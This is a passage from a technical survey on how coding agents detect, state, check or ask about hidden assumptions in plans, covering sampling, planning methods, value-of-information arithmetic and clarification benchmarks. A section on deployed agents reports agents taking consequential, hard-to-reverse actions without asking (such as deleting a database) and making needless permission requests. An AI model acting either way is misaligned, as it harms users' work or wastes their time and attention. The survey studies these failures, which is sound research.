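Some later work has improved the choice of input. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) selects the question with the highest expected information gain, a measure of how much the answer should reduce uncertainty. Suppose that an input divides the sampled programs into groups with the same output, and that the groups contain shares p₁, p₂ and so on of the programs. If every program is equally likely to be the right one, the expected gain in bits is

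−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

An input that splits ten programs evenly into two groups provides 1 bit of information, while one that separates a single program from the other nine provides only 0.47 bits.

### When every sample makes the same choice

Sampling reveals an assumption only if the model's programs behave differently. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) found that they often don't. One MBPP task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs always returned the largest number, whether whole or decimal, while the benchmark's tests required the largest whole number. Because the programs all behaved the same way, ClarifyGPT would not have generated a clarifying question.

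Richter and Papadakis tested three models on versions of the MBPP tasks that other researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They sampled ten programs per task. On 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of defect, all ten programs behaved the same on every test input. Some of these programs were correct, but on 23% to 55% of the tasks, all ten agreed and were wrong. The models are no longer current, so the exact rates may have changed.

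Taking more samples helps, but it gets expensive. If the model produces a different reading with probability ε each time, the chance that k samples all miss it is (1 − ε)ᵏ. To bring that chance down to δ, the number of samples must be at least

k = log δ / log(1 − ε)

If a model produces a particular reading of a request one time in ten, ten samples will miss that reading about 35% of the time. Detecting a reading that occurs one time in a hundred, with 95% confidence, takes about 300 samples. Richter and Papadakis estimated that this would cost over $391 for 378 small exercises with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even with that many samples, sampling can't reveal what the user meant if the model never produces that reading.

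They also simulated the conversations that follow when samples disagree. On the ambiguous tasks, asking questions raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, from 36.4% to 51.3%, compared with 75.8% on the original, clearer requests. Part of the remaining gap exists because each question concerns a difference between samples. If two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an empty list, the model asks about empty lists, even if the error lies elsewhere.

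After one round of questions, the share of tasks on which every sample was wrong in the same way rose from 23.0% to 37.3%, even though accuracy improved over the same conversations. Answers make the samples agree more, so errors that used to be scattered become consistent. People can therefore mistake agreement after a conversation for success.

### Constructing a disagreement

A model can name a point that the request leaves open and write two programs that differ on it, instead of waiting for samples to disagree. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, Mitsui (2026) gives the example of a function that computes the volume of a sphere from its radius. The model notes that the request doesn't mention negative radii, then writes one program that raises an error for them and another that uses the value as given. It then looks for an input on which the two differ. Both return the same volume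 for a radius of 3.5, but for a radius of −2 one raises an error and the other returns −33.51. The user picks the result they want.

Mitsui stores the open point, the input and the chosen result together as a "decision pin". Software can later run the input on the real program to check whether the program respects the decision. Ordinary tests often can't do this. Of 600 test suites that models wrote for the same kind of task, 42.7% contained no test that distinguished the two readings.

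In an experiment on 40 small functions, each with one known open point, two models each found an input that separated the two readings for 37 of the functions. When the models only named open points and suggested an input for each, one succeeded on 31 functions and the other on 36, so the extra programs helped one model considerably and the other hardly at all. The check can also mislead. For one function, an input separated the programs only because one had an unrelated bug. Mitsui didn't run TiCoder on the same tasks, so the experiment doesn't directly compare constructing disagreements with waiting for them.

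Another option is to compare programs from different models, as *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) recommends. Mitsui cites a study of ambiguous requests in which two programs from the same model behaved differently on 28% of inputs, and programs from different models on 57%. Some of those differences must be errors rather than alternative readings of the request, but a second model evidently adds variety.

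All these experiments used small functions that run in isolation, but an agent can't run a plan. To compare behaviour while planning, it would have to write throwaway versions of the change and run them against a copy of the database and file storage. This could be worth doing for the export ticket, because one version would reply to a request with the file and another with a job number, which would make the choice clear. But the ticket's author may not know about the partner's script and could well pick the job number.

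### Working backwards through a plan

Classical AI planning offers a way to examine a plan without running anything. A planner in this tradition works with actions that have preconditions, which must be true before the action, and effects, which are true after it. In the notation of *A Domain-Independent Algorithm for Plan Adaptation*, a causal link

Sᵢ —Q→ Sⱼ

means that step Sᵢ supplies the condition Q that step Sⱼ needs. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (2024) puts the purpose plainly: causal links "record the reason for adding" a step to the plan.

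The planner works backwards from the goal. It picks an open precondition, which is a condition that no step supplies yet, and finds or adds a step that supplies it. Each added step brings its own preconditions, so the process repeats. A dummy first step supplies the conditions that are true at the start. The planner also looks for threats, which are steps that could destroy a condition while another step still needs it. The plan is finished when it has no open preconditions and no threats.

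Part of the export plan looks like this:

- `models.py` —a table exists for export jobs→ `worker.py`
- `worker.py` —a link to the finished file exists→ goal
- start —the migration may run now→ `models.py`
- start —callers can collect the file later→ goal

Edits make the first two conditions true, while the last two are assumed to be true from the start. If nobody has checked one of these starting conditions and the plan doesn't mention it, it is a hidden assumption.

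The same structure is useful for testing the plan's reason for changing each file. If the reason is that some condition is missing, then a fact showing that the condition is met another way would make the edit unnecessary.

| File | Reason for change | Fact that would make the edit unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| `export.py` | Building the file takes longer than the connection lasts | The ten-second limit on uploads causes the failure, and raising it would be enough |
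| `models.py` | There is nowhere to keep a job's status or link | The system that queues background tasks already stores both |
| `worker.py` | No background task builds exports | Another service already builds the same files every night |

The agent can investigate each of these facts, mostly by reading code. Looking into the first would show whether it has misdiagnosed the timeout.

This test checks only whether an edit is needed. To find what an edit might break, the agent has to look for threats. The change to `export.py` destroys the condition "the reply contains the file", which the partner's script needs. A planner that knew about the script would detect this threat immediately. If the script is unknown, the plan contains no link for the edit to threaten and looks complete. Even then, the agent can list the conditions that each edit destroys and state in the plan that it assumes nothing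 else relies on them.

Causal links also help an agent revise its plan after a correction. The planner in *A Domain-Independent Algorithm for Plan Adaptation* records the reasons behind each plan so that it can later adapt the plan to a new problem. If a reviewer rejects an assumption, the agent can follow its links to the steps that have to change. AssumptionMiner's targeted rewriting has no such links between assumptions, so changing one could break the code for another.

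The case for using causal links in this way is still an argument by analogy with classical planning, where people write down the preconditions and effects of every action. A coding agent has to list these itself and may miss some.

### Where silent defaults come from

Many hidden assumptions are habits or copies of nearby code. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in 5,625 trials with four agents, built on two Anthropic models and two OpenAI models. In most trials, the agent added a new endpoint, an address that other programs can call, to a small web application for task and project management. They examined six choices that the request left open, such as whether to return an ID as a number or as text, and their tests accepted either option.

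With all the existing endpoints removed, the agents made the same default choice in 359 of 360 trials. The default was always the most direct one, such as returning the ID as the database stores it. This uniformity helps explain why repeated sampling can find nothing. It also suggests that using a second company's model won't always help, even though the study Mitsui cites found greater variety.

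When all the existing endpoints did the opposite of the agents' default, the agents followed the existing code, again in 359 of 360 trials, although their instructions told them to follow the repository's conventions. In four open-source repositories, the task gave no guidance on how to handle errors, and agents copied the error handling of nearby code in all 945 successful attempts that the researchers could classify. For the response format, they followed nearby code against their default in 148 of 210 trials.

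Agents' choices depended heavily on where the examples were. Three example files for the same kind of data led agents to adopt the less usual option in 347 of 360 trials, while three files for a neighbouring kind of data did so in 13 of 360. With one OpenAI model, moving two examples between files changed the result from 0 out of 15 to 15 out of 15. A reviewer who reads only the plan would not know that a choice depended on the examples' location.

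Existing code shows what earlier programmers chose but rarely why, so an agent can't easily tell a requirement from a habit. Explicit instructions work much better than examples. When every existing endpoint used the other option, a written rule that took priority over existing code succeeded in 59 of 60 trials, while a code example alone succeeded in 38 of 60.

Sometimes the agent has already noticed the alternative. In 45 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, neighbouring files used a different ID format, and the agent explicitly discussed the conflict in 22 of the transcripts. It followed the nearest files every time. In cases like these, disclosure would mostly mean repeating in the plan what the agent had already written while working. The agent could also name the file it copied, so that a reviewer who remembers why the file was written that way could say whether the reason still applies.

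### Choices the model doesn't recognise

A model can report an assumption only if it can come up with an alternative. AssumptionMiner prompts the model for an alternative directly. Sampling works only if an alternative appears in the programs, and working backwards works only if the model can identify a condition that might be false. Mitsui acknowledges this limit in the 40-function benchmark. A model drafted the benchmark's open points, so the benchmark may omit important ones that a model can't identify as open.

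A model can identify the export plan's assumptions about callers and the migration, because it is easy to imagine a caller that can't collect the file later or a company that restricts migrations.

The model has much less information about other constraints. Suppose the company's background tasks run on a server in another country, and a contract with one customer forbids processing its records there. The export plan moves the work to that server. The agent knows `worker.py` only as the place for background tasks, so it may not see the location as a choice. Every sampled version of the plan would probably use the same file, and the list of preconditions would include the location only if the model happened to think of it. Probes of the model's internal representations couldn't recover the contract either, because the agent never had that information. Someone who knows the contract could catch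 the problem if the plan says where the exports will run.

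## Choosing whether to check, ask, state or proceed

Even a small plan depends on dozens of assumptions, and a reviewer who had to confirm every one would soon stop reading. For each assumption, the agent can check it, ask someone about it, state it in the plan, or proceed without mentioning it. The best choice depends on how likely the assumption is to be wrong and how much harm an error would do, compared with the time and effort needed to find out.

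### The value of information

In decision theory, the value of information is the expected benefit of learning something before acting. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to agents that must decide whether to question a user. Let V be the expected value of the agent's best action, given what it believes. For a question q with possible answers y,

VoI(q) = Σ P(y) × V(after answer y) − V(now)

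The agent should ask only if the value of the answer outweighs the burden of asking, which is mostly the user's time and attention. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that an answer has no positive value if it doesn't change what the agent does later.

Expected information gain, the measure in bits from the previous section, does not measure how useful the answer is. Suppose there is an even chance that users would prefer an on-screen message to an email about their export, and correcting a wrong guess takes four minutes. Asking provides 1 bit and saves two minutes on average. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that some caller can't collect its file later, and correcting that takes two hours. Asking provides only 0.72 bits but saves 24 minutes on average.

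The same reasoning gives a simple comparison of expected losses. Let p be the probability that the assumption is wrong and L the loss if nobody notices until the work is finished. Stating the assumption costs s, and the reviewer catches a share r of errors. Asking costs a and always resolves the question. The expected costs are:

- Proceed: pL
- State: s + (1 − r)pL
- Ask: a

This assumes that correcting the plan takes no time, which is nearly true before any code exists. Here are the times in minutes, using invented numbers: L = 120, s = 1, r = 60% and a = 12.

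| Chance of error | Proceed | State | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 12 |
| 20% | 24 | 10.6 | 12 |
| 50% | 60 | 25 | 12 |

Each option's expected loss is a straight line in p, so the best choice changes where two lines cross. Proceeding is best when p is below s/(rL), or about 1.4%. Asking is best when p is above (a − s)/((1 − r)L), or about 23%. Between these thresholds, the agent should state the assumption. Both thresholds are lower for a load-bearing assumption because its L is large.

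Stating does well here because it takes little time, but its advantage depends on the reviewer paying attention. If a long list of trivial assumptions reduces the catch rate to 30%, the expected time lost by stating is 17.8 minutes when the chance of error is 20%, and asking becomes the better choice. Each item added to the list therefore takes a minute to read and can also make the reviewer less likely to catch a wrong assumption.

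Asking helps only if the person asked knows the answer. Suppose the ticket's author has an even chance of knowing about the partner's script, and otherwise tells the agent that there is no problem. At a 20% chance of error, the expected time lost by asking is 12 + 0.5 × 24 = 24 minutes, the same as by proceeding. At 50%, it is 42 minutes, compared with 25 for stating the assumption in a plan that more people may read.

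### What a cheap check can settle

Suppose the agent can time each step of the export, and that doing so is equivalent to two minutes of somebody's work. If the timings always show whether the database query causes the timeout, the total for checking is two minutes at any value of p. At a 20% chance of error, the totals for stating and asking are much higher, so the agent should usually check facts about the code before involving anyone.

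A search of the repository won't find the partner's script even if it exists. The search takes two minutes and leaves the chance of error at 20%, so the agent still has to state the assumption, and the total is 12.6 minutes instead of 10.6. The same is true of the migration policy.

The more serious danger is that the agent takes the empty search as evidence that no such caller exists. How far an empty search should reassure it depends on d, the probability that the search would have found the problem if there were one:

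p′ = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Searching the repository can't reveal the script, so d is zero and p′ equals p. The web server's logs are a better place to look. If they have a 50% chance of revealing the script, an empty search reduces the probability that it exists from 20% to about 11%. Searching the logs, then stating the assumption if nothing turns up, loses 7.7 minutes on average, so the search is worthwhile. But finding nothing wouldn't prove that no such caller exists.

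### Having a model estimate the values

In practice, the agent has to estimate p. Dong and colleagues prompted a language model for its probabilities and for the answers a user might give, and took the stakes from each task. They tested this method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was to keep asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. A fixed threshold ignores the stakes. Confidence of 80% may be enough for the wording of an email but not for a change that could break a customer's script.

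*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds the possibility that the user will correct the agent after it acts. Its method, REVOIR, needs no training and goes through three steps at each turn.

1. A language model proposes several hypotheses about what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation.
2. The model drafts possible questions and actions, then simulates what would follow. For a question, it picks a hypothesis, writes the answer such a user would give, updates its scores and estimates how good its next action would be. For an action, it estimates the result under each hypothesis. If the user can object, it also simulates the objection and a second attempt.
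3. It subtracts the cost to the user of reading and replying. If the best question is then worth more than the best action, the agent asks it. Otherwise the agent acts.

The first test used a simulated user and CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous factual questions. When the agent's first answer was final, REVOIR answered more accurately than agents that simply reasoned step by step about whether to ask. Methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty were nearly as accurate, but with GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR.

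The researchers then let the user correct wrong answers. With a small open model, REVOIR was the only method that reduced the total number of questions and corrections, because it often estimated that acting and being corrected would be better than asking. More reasoning alone did not produce this behaviour. An ordinary agent built on GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above "low".

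In the second test, ADAPT, an agent cooks in a simulated household for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR asked all its questions before committing to a plan, much as a coding agent would in plan mode. Given other users' preferences as examples, it satisfied 56.0% of new users' preferences. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR.

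The result about corrections is encouraging for stating assumptions, since that also gives the user a chance to correct them. But neither test involved code, and the simulated users knew what they wanted and objected when they didn't get it. The person who wrote the export ticket might approve the plan and learn about the script a day later.

REVOIR also looks only one step ahead, so it undervalues questions that are useful because they lead to other questions. The answer to "Who would know what else calls the export address?" wouldn't change the plan itself, but it could lead the agent to the right colleague. Like the extraction methods in the previous section, REVOIR can't ask about a possibility that the model doesn't generate. An alternative to making these estimates at every turn is to train a model to decide when to ask, as *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) does.

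### Explaining a plan to someone with different beliefs

The value of stating an assumption also depends on what the reviewer already believes. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) studies plans that look wrong to a person only because the person's understanding of the situation differs from the planner's.

One example is Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before moving, or it may topple over. Its plan for moving a block is to pick it up, tuck, move and put it down. Someone who doesn't know about the balance problem will think the tuck is a waste of time. The robot can fix this by telling them one fact, that moving requires a tucked arm.

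In their terms, the robot and the person each have a model, consisting of the starting facts, the goal and what each action requires and does. A plan π is the cheapest in the robot's model but not in the person's. A complete explanation is a set of corrections to the person's model that produces a new model M̂ in which

C(π, M̂) = C\*(M̂)

C is the cost of π, and C\* is the lowest cost of any plan in M̂. The shortest such explanation leaves out every difference that doesn't affect the person's view of this plan.

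The researchers tested this by deleting random parts of the person's model. In problems about a planetary rover, the models differed in ten places, but correcting one or two was enough, whereas problems about transporting goods required correcting four or all five of the differences. A short explanation can also stop working when the person learns more. If they discover that Fetch must crouch before moving, but don't know that tucking also lowers the torso, the plan will seem to lack a step.

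A reviewer who believes that every export takes five seconds would think the background job in the export plan is needlessly complex. The agent should tell them that large exports exceed the thirty-second limit, but it needn't describe every table it read.

However, model reconciliation assumes that the planner is right and corrects only the person. With hidden assumptions, the reviewer often knows the fact the agent is missing, like the colleague who knows about the script. Reconciliation also gives the agent nothing to disclose when the reviewer shares its mistake. A manager who has never heard of the script will think the plan is fine, but the agent should still state the assumption in case someone else reads the plan.

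The agent must also estimate what the reviewer believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that the robot already knew the person's beliefs, but acknowledged that in practice it would have to learn them. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls that assumption unrealistic for assistive robotics and uses a language model to predict where the person's beliefs differ from the robot's. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes another approach, which is to find one explanation that works for several possible sets of beliefs. This would suit a plan with several readers.

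Language models aren't reliably good at this kind of inference. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, gave models a planning problem, a person's mistaken version of it and the plan that person expected. The models had to infer the person's unstated goals. Qwen3.5-27B, generally the best, identified all the hidden goals and added no false ones in 56% of the rover problems but only 15% of the satellite problems. None of the models asked questions unless prompted, though asking helped considerably in some domains. The task was easier than a coding agent's because the models were given the person's mistaken beliefs.

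*BASIS* (2026) reports that an agent may correctly infer a user's beliefs when asked about them, yet still treat the user's instruction as complete and carry it out literally.

### Assumptions written as executable checks

An agent can also write a check that runs alongside the program and raises an alarm if an assumption turns out to be false. This can help somebody notice the mistake sooner, but it doesn't prevent it.

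In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) tested how well agents write such checks. The agents wrote programs for five domains, including arcade games and a simulated web service, and improved the programs until they scored well. The researchers told some agents to state what each rule in the program relied on and to check it at every step. They then changed the environment in ways the agents had not seen and counted the failures that raised no alarm.

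Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote checks that missed 52% of the failures in the arcade game Seaquest, 64% in the web service and 89% in AppWorld, a set of simulated applications. The checks caught every failure only in the survival game Craftax, where there were eight.

In the game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and rescues divers. A program checked that the number of divers aboard rose by one each time the submarine reached a diver. After the researchers changed the game so that the divers swam away, the submarine never reached another one. The check had nothing to test, so it raised no alarm when rescues fell to zero.

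Codex could usually fix these failures once someone called it back. It repaired 69 of the 77 failures that had raised no alarm in Seaquest, and all 92 in the web service and AppWorld. It also wrote much better checks after Cao and colleagues added a paragraph explaining that only a failed check would call it back. In new programs, the share of missed failures fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. Cao and colleagues had predicted that the misses would persist. Three open models given the same paragraph still missed 84% to 100% of failures.

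All 16 of the new Seaquest programs checked that rescues kept happening, which no earlier program had done. The export plan likewise needs to check that the partner receives the files. A check that the server creates a link for every job would keep passing even if the partner received nothing, whereas the alert for uncollected files from the obstacle analysis would go off after the first missed file.

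Checking everything doesn't work either. When the researchers told Codex to record every kind of object and the range of every number, its monitors missed no failures but raised alarms in 99.8% of the unchanged games. The miss rates are approximate, because five of the changes caused 187 of the 295 Seaquest failures and the other domains had few programs. The broader finding that agents tend to check the mechanism and neglect the outcome seems more reliable.

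### When later work builds on an error

The worked comparison assumed that an error loses 120 minutes, but the loss can grow if the agent keeps building on the mistake. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, studied this with 280 chains of 20 coding requests, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. Ten agents worked through each chain. Each request began in a new conversation, with the code left by the previous request. Hidden tests graded the result, and the agent did not see the grades.

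On average, the agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of the chains. This gap doesn't by itself show that mistakes cause further mistakes. If each of 20 independent requests had a 95% chance of success, all 20 would succeed only 36% of the time.

Better evidence comes from changing the code that a request builds on. Agents did almost as well on their own verified code as on the developers' code. After an unnoticed mistake, the next request failed about twice as often. Some of this increase arose because requests that follow mistakes tend to be harder, but the same requests still failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when agents started from the developers' code. The odds of failure roughly doubled with each further unnoticed mistake. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on the next request was 93.9% with no failed requests beneath it, 89.4% with one, 78.3% with two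 and 69.1% with three or more.

Telling agents that verification had failed and allowing one repair after each failed request raised chain completion from 51% to 59%. Mistakes that the agents repaired no longer harmed later requests. For the two models tested, one round of feedback naming the failing tests worked about as well as three rounds saying only that something was wrong.

These were coding errors against a fixed specification, not mistaken beliefs about what a partner needs, so the exact rates may not carry over. But an unnoticed assumption can spread in the same way. If four later tickets build on the export change and each adds 30 minutes of rework, L rises from 120 to 240 minutes. At a 20% chance of error, the expected time lost is then 20.2 minutes for stating and still 12 for asking. Asking now loses the least time once the chance of error passes about 11%, down from 23%. An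 agent working unattended through a queue of tickets should therefore ask more readily than one whose user tests each change.

### When agents stop and when developers want them to

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of what a deployed agent does. From a sample of 500,000 completed turns, it lists common reasons why Claude Code stopped:

| Reason for stopping | Share |
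|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect its behaviour. People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Many of those interruptions presumably concerned assumptions that the agent could have stated or asked about earlier. However, Claude assigned the reasons, and privacy rules prevented staff from checking the underlying conversations by hand.

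Anthropic also found that Claude Code paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic counted interruptions while the agent was working. Baumann and colleagues also counted complaints in the user's next message, which probably explains why they found a much higher rate of user objections.

Developers' preferences broadly match what comparing expected losses would recommend. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. It found that 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, where L is large, and 57% when instructions were ambiguous, where p is large. The most common reason for intervening, cited by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. The sample wasn't representative, and the developers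 were describing their own habits.

A check-in helps only if the developer reads it. Among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without looking closely. This gives reason to doubt that listing the agent's assumptions is enough for a reviewer to catch 60% of the errors in them.

Agents can ask too little or too much. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) classified 6,623 failures that users described on Reddit. Under-escalation, which means taking a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking, accounted for 276 (4.2%), and unnecessary requests for permission or input accounted for 81 (1.2%). These counts don't reliably show how often agents make each mistake, because people are more likely to post about a deleted database than a tedious question. The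 paper also found no correlation between how often Reddit users reported each kind of failure and how often participants in a separate study had experienced it.

How disruptive it is to ask also depends on the question and the person. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), some of an agent's questions gave programmers ideas they hadn't considered, while others interrupted them with irrelevant detail. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, and differences between activities such as testing and planning explained only 2.1%. A single rule for when to ask is therefore unlikely to suit a whole team. Yet *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) found no deployed coding agent whose public documentation described a meaningful cost of interruption.

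## How well coding agents ask clarifying questions

A clarifying question helps only if the agent notices that information is missing, asks for it clearly and uses the answer. Researchers measure these skills with clarification benchmarks, sets of incomplete coding tasks that come with a simulated user. When instructed to ask questions, the best agents now learn a great deal from the user. But they often stop asking too early, and sometimes their code doesn't follow the user's answers.

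### From a complete task to an incomplete one

Most of these benchmarks work in roughly the same way.

1. Researchers take a coding task that has a complete description and tests for the finished code.
2. They remove some information from the description.
3. They give the complete version to a simulated user.
4. The agent gets the shortened version and can question the simulated user.
5. The original tests grade the agent's code.

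Some researchers also run the tasks without letting the agent ask, and again with the complete description from the start. Let H be the success rate when the information stays hidden, I the rate when the agent can ask, and F the rate with the full description. The share of the lost performance that asking recovers is

(I − H) / (F − H)

If an agent solves 20% of tasks with information hidden, 50% after asking questions and 60% with the full description, asking has recovered three quarters of the performance lost to the missing information.

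Mu and colleagues added simulated users to their 2023 study of ClarifyGPT because tests with people were expensive and hard to reproduce. HumanEvalComm, an early benchmark, used short Python exercises rewritten to be ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete, and checked whether models asked useful questions. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *ClarifyCodeBench* that HumanEvalComm didn't record exactly what was unclear in each exercise.

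Two PhD students built a benchmark by deleting one to three pieces of information from each of 419 programming problems and writing the question that would recover each piece. An agent earns 1/log₂(i + 1) points for asking a question that recovers deleted information in turn i, which is 1 point in the first turn and 0.63 in the second. Its score is its total points divided by the most it could have earned in the number of turns it used. An agent that asks one of two necessary questions and then stops therefore gets full marks, although a separate score penalises stopping early.

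The best model scored 0.30 out of 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.29 questions per task. When two pieces of information were missing, no model asked about both in more than 8% of tasks. These models date from 2024 and 2025 and had no tools for exploring a repository.

### Noticing, asking and using the answer

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested the three skills separately on real repositories. GPT-4o shortened the 500 GitHub issues in SWE-bench Verified, keeping the technical terms but cutting much of the detail. Another GPT-4o played the user. It had the complete issue and the names of the files to change, and it replied "I don't have that information" to questions about anything else.

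To test whether agents notice missing information, the researchers randomly gave each agent either the complete or the shortened issue and checked whether it asked anything in its first three turns. In the neutral instructions, they told the agent it could ask if something was unclear, and in the strong instructions, they told it that asking was critical to success. The table shows how often each agent asked.

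| Model | Shortened issue, neutral | Shortened issue, strong | Complete issue, neutral | Complete issue, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 82% | 8% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 90% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 34% | 0% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% | 6% | 30% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 94% | 46% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only the two Sonnet models distinguished the issues fairly well. Llama asked about almost everything when strongly encouraged, so its questions didn't show that it had noticed a gap.

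For the other two skills, the instructions required the agents to ask questions. The researchers measured how much each agent learned by converting the text it had before and after the conversation into vectors and computing their cosine distance, 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.171 with an average of 4.03 questions, and Qwen 3 Coder scored 0.179 with 6.02. Sonnet needed fewer questions because it explored the code first and asked about what it couldn't find there. Deepseek often asked about implementation details that a user was unlikely to know.

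This distance measures how much the text changed, but not whether the change was useful. Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned almost the same amount, yet Haiku solved 26.8% of the issues and Sonnet 39.6%. Qwen sometimes asked which files to change, received the answer, and then searched for the files anyway.

Every model solved significantly more issues when it could ask questions, but fewer than when it had the complete issue. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-information success rate, while Llama reached 54%. These percentages are I/F, which overstates how much asking helped because the agents could solve some issues without asking. In the invented example above, I/F would be 83%, although asking recovered only 75% of the loss. The paper gives conflicting success rates for Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder, so their results at this step are less certain.

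Newer models have surpassed these success rates, and Qwen now asks questions. In SWE-Clar, a benchmark from October 2026, Qwen-3.8 Max got simulated clients to state 220 hidden requirements in full. But SWE-Clar tells agents to ask, so it doesn't show whether they would notice the gaps unprompted. Claude Code rarely asked for clarification in the real sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, which suggests that newer models are still reluctant to ask.

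### Commissions from paying clients

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) based *SWE-Clar* on 100 software jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Each client had paid at least $4,000. GPT-6 Astra read the original request and the messages between client and freelancer, then extracted the requirements that mattered, including some the client only implied. Two reviewers with industry experience checked that the requirements, questions and tests were consistent.

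The agent starts with an incomplete request and some files. It can ask a simulated client any number of questions, but it can't write code until it ends the conversation. A supervisor model checks each of the client's replies before the agent sees it. Two separate runs then start from this conversation.

In the first run, the agent writes the software, which has to pass every test. In the second, it answers questions about what the client wants, such as which cancellations qualify for a refund. There are 512 of these questions, about five per task. A correct answer scores 1, a partly correct one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The runs are separate because a question about refunds could alert the agent to a rule it had missed.

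GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, passing 67% of the tasks and scoring 87.5% on understanding. Claude Opus 5 passed 63% and scored 84.0%. The 95% confidence interval for Astra's pass rate runs from 58% to 76%, so its lead could be due to chance. Astra also helped write the tasks, tests and reference solutions, which may have given it an advantage.

The pass rate is strict because one failed requirement fails the whole task. Astra met 88.5% of the individual requirements. If every task had five requirements and failures were independent, it would have passed 54% of the tasks (0.885⁵). Its actual pass rate was higher because failures tended to occur together.

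Li and colleagues ran two of the cheaper models under three conditions.

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna: tasks passed | GPT-5.6 Luna: understanding | GLM-5.3 Flash: tasks passed | GLM-5.3 Flash: understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions allowed | 6% | 41.4% | 5% | 35.1% |
| Questions before coding | 49% | 71.8% | 39% | 73.2% |
| Complete requirements | 75% | 93.1% | 71% | 96.2% |

By the formula above, asking recovered 62.3% of the lost performance for Luna and 51.5% for Flash. Some of that gain may have little to do with the client's wishes, because the tests work only if the program starts a certain way and uses certain input and output formats, and the instructions tell agents to ask about these details. An agent that can't ask may build a suitable program and still fail the tests. But understanding rose by 30 and 38 points, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

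### Where requirements get lost

Most of the loss happens during the conversation. After excluding unusually long or short conversations, Li and colleagues found that agents got the client to fully state an average of only 33.6% to 53.7% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. Agents could infer some of the rest from partial answers and the files. Still, they could ask any number of questions and chose when to stop.

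Misunderstanding is less common. Agents later gave wrong answers on 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had stated in full, and partly correct answers on 2.4% to 14.9%. GPT-6 Astra gave wrong answers on 3.2% and partly correct answers on 2.4%.

An agent can also understand a requirement and fail to implement it. Astra explained 404 of the 512 requirements correctly, but its code failed the tests for about a tenth of those. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly said that malformed data should cause an error while a valid empty history should return empty results. But its code converted the input to a list before checking it, so an invalid empty dictionary became a valid empty list.

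The timing of questions also matters. When the agents could keep asking questions while they coded, Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26% and Flash's from 39% to 13%. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused assumptions they had abandoned with current requirements. The study tested only these two models, but its result supports resolving questions during planning. Gulati and colleagues' evidence that information is less valuable when it arrives late supports this too.

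### Other designs

Recent benchmarks differ mainly in what the simulated user does. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the agent build a whole project and ask for the missing requirements. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) and *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulate a user who also reviews and corrects the agent's work. *PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) adds requirements that depend on who the user is. For example, the user might be a shop owner who can't install software.

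| Benchmark | Tasks | Simulated user | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
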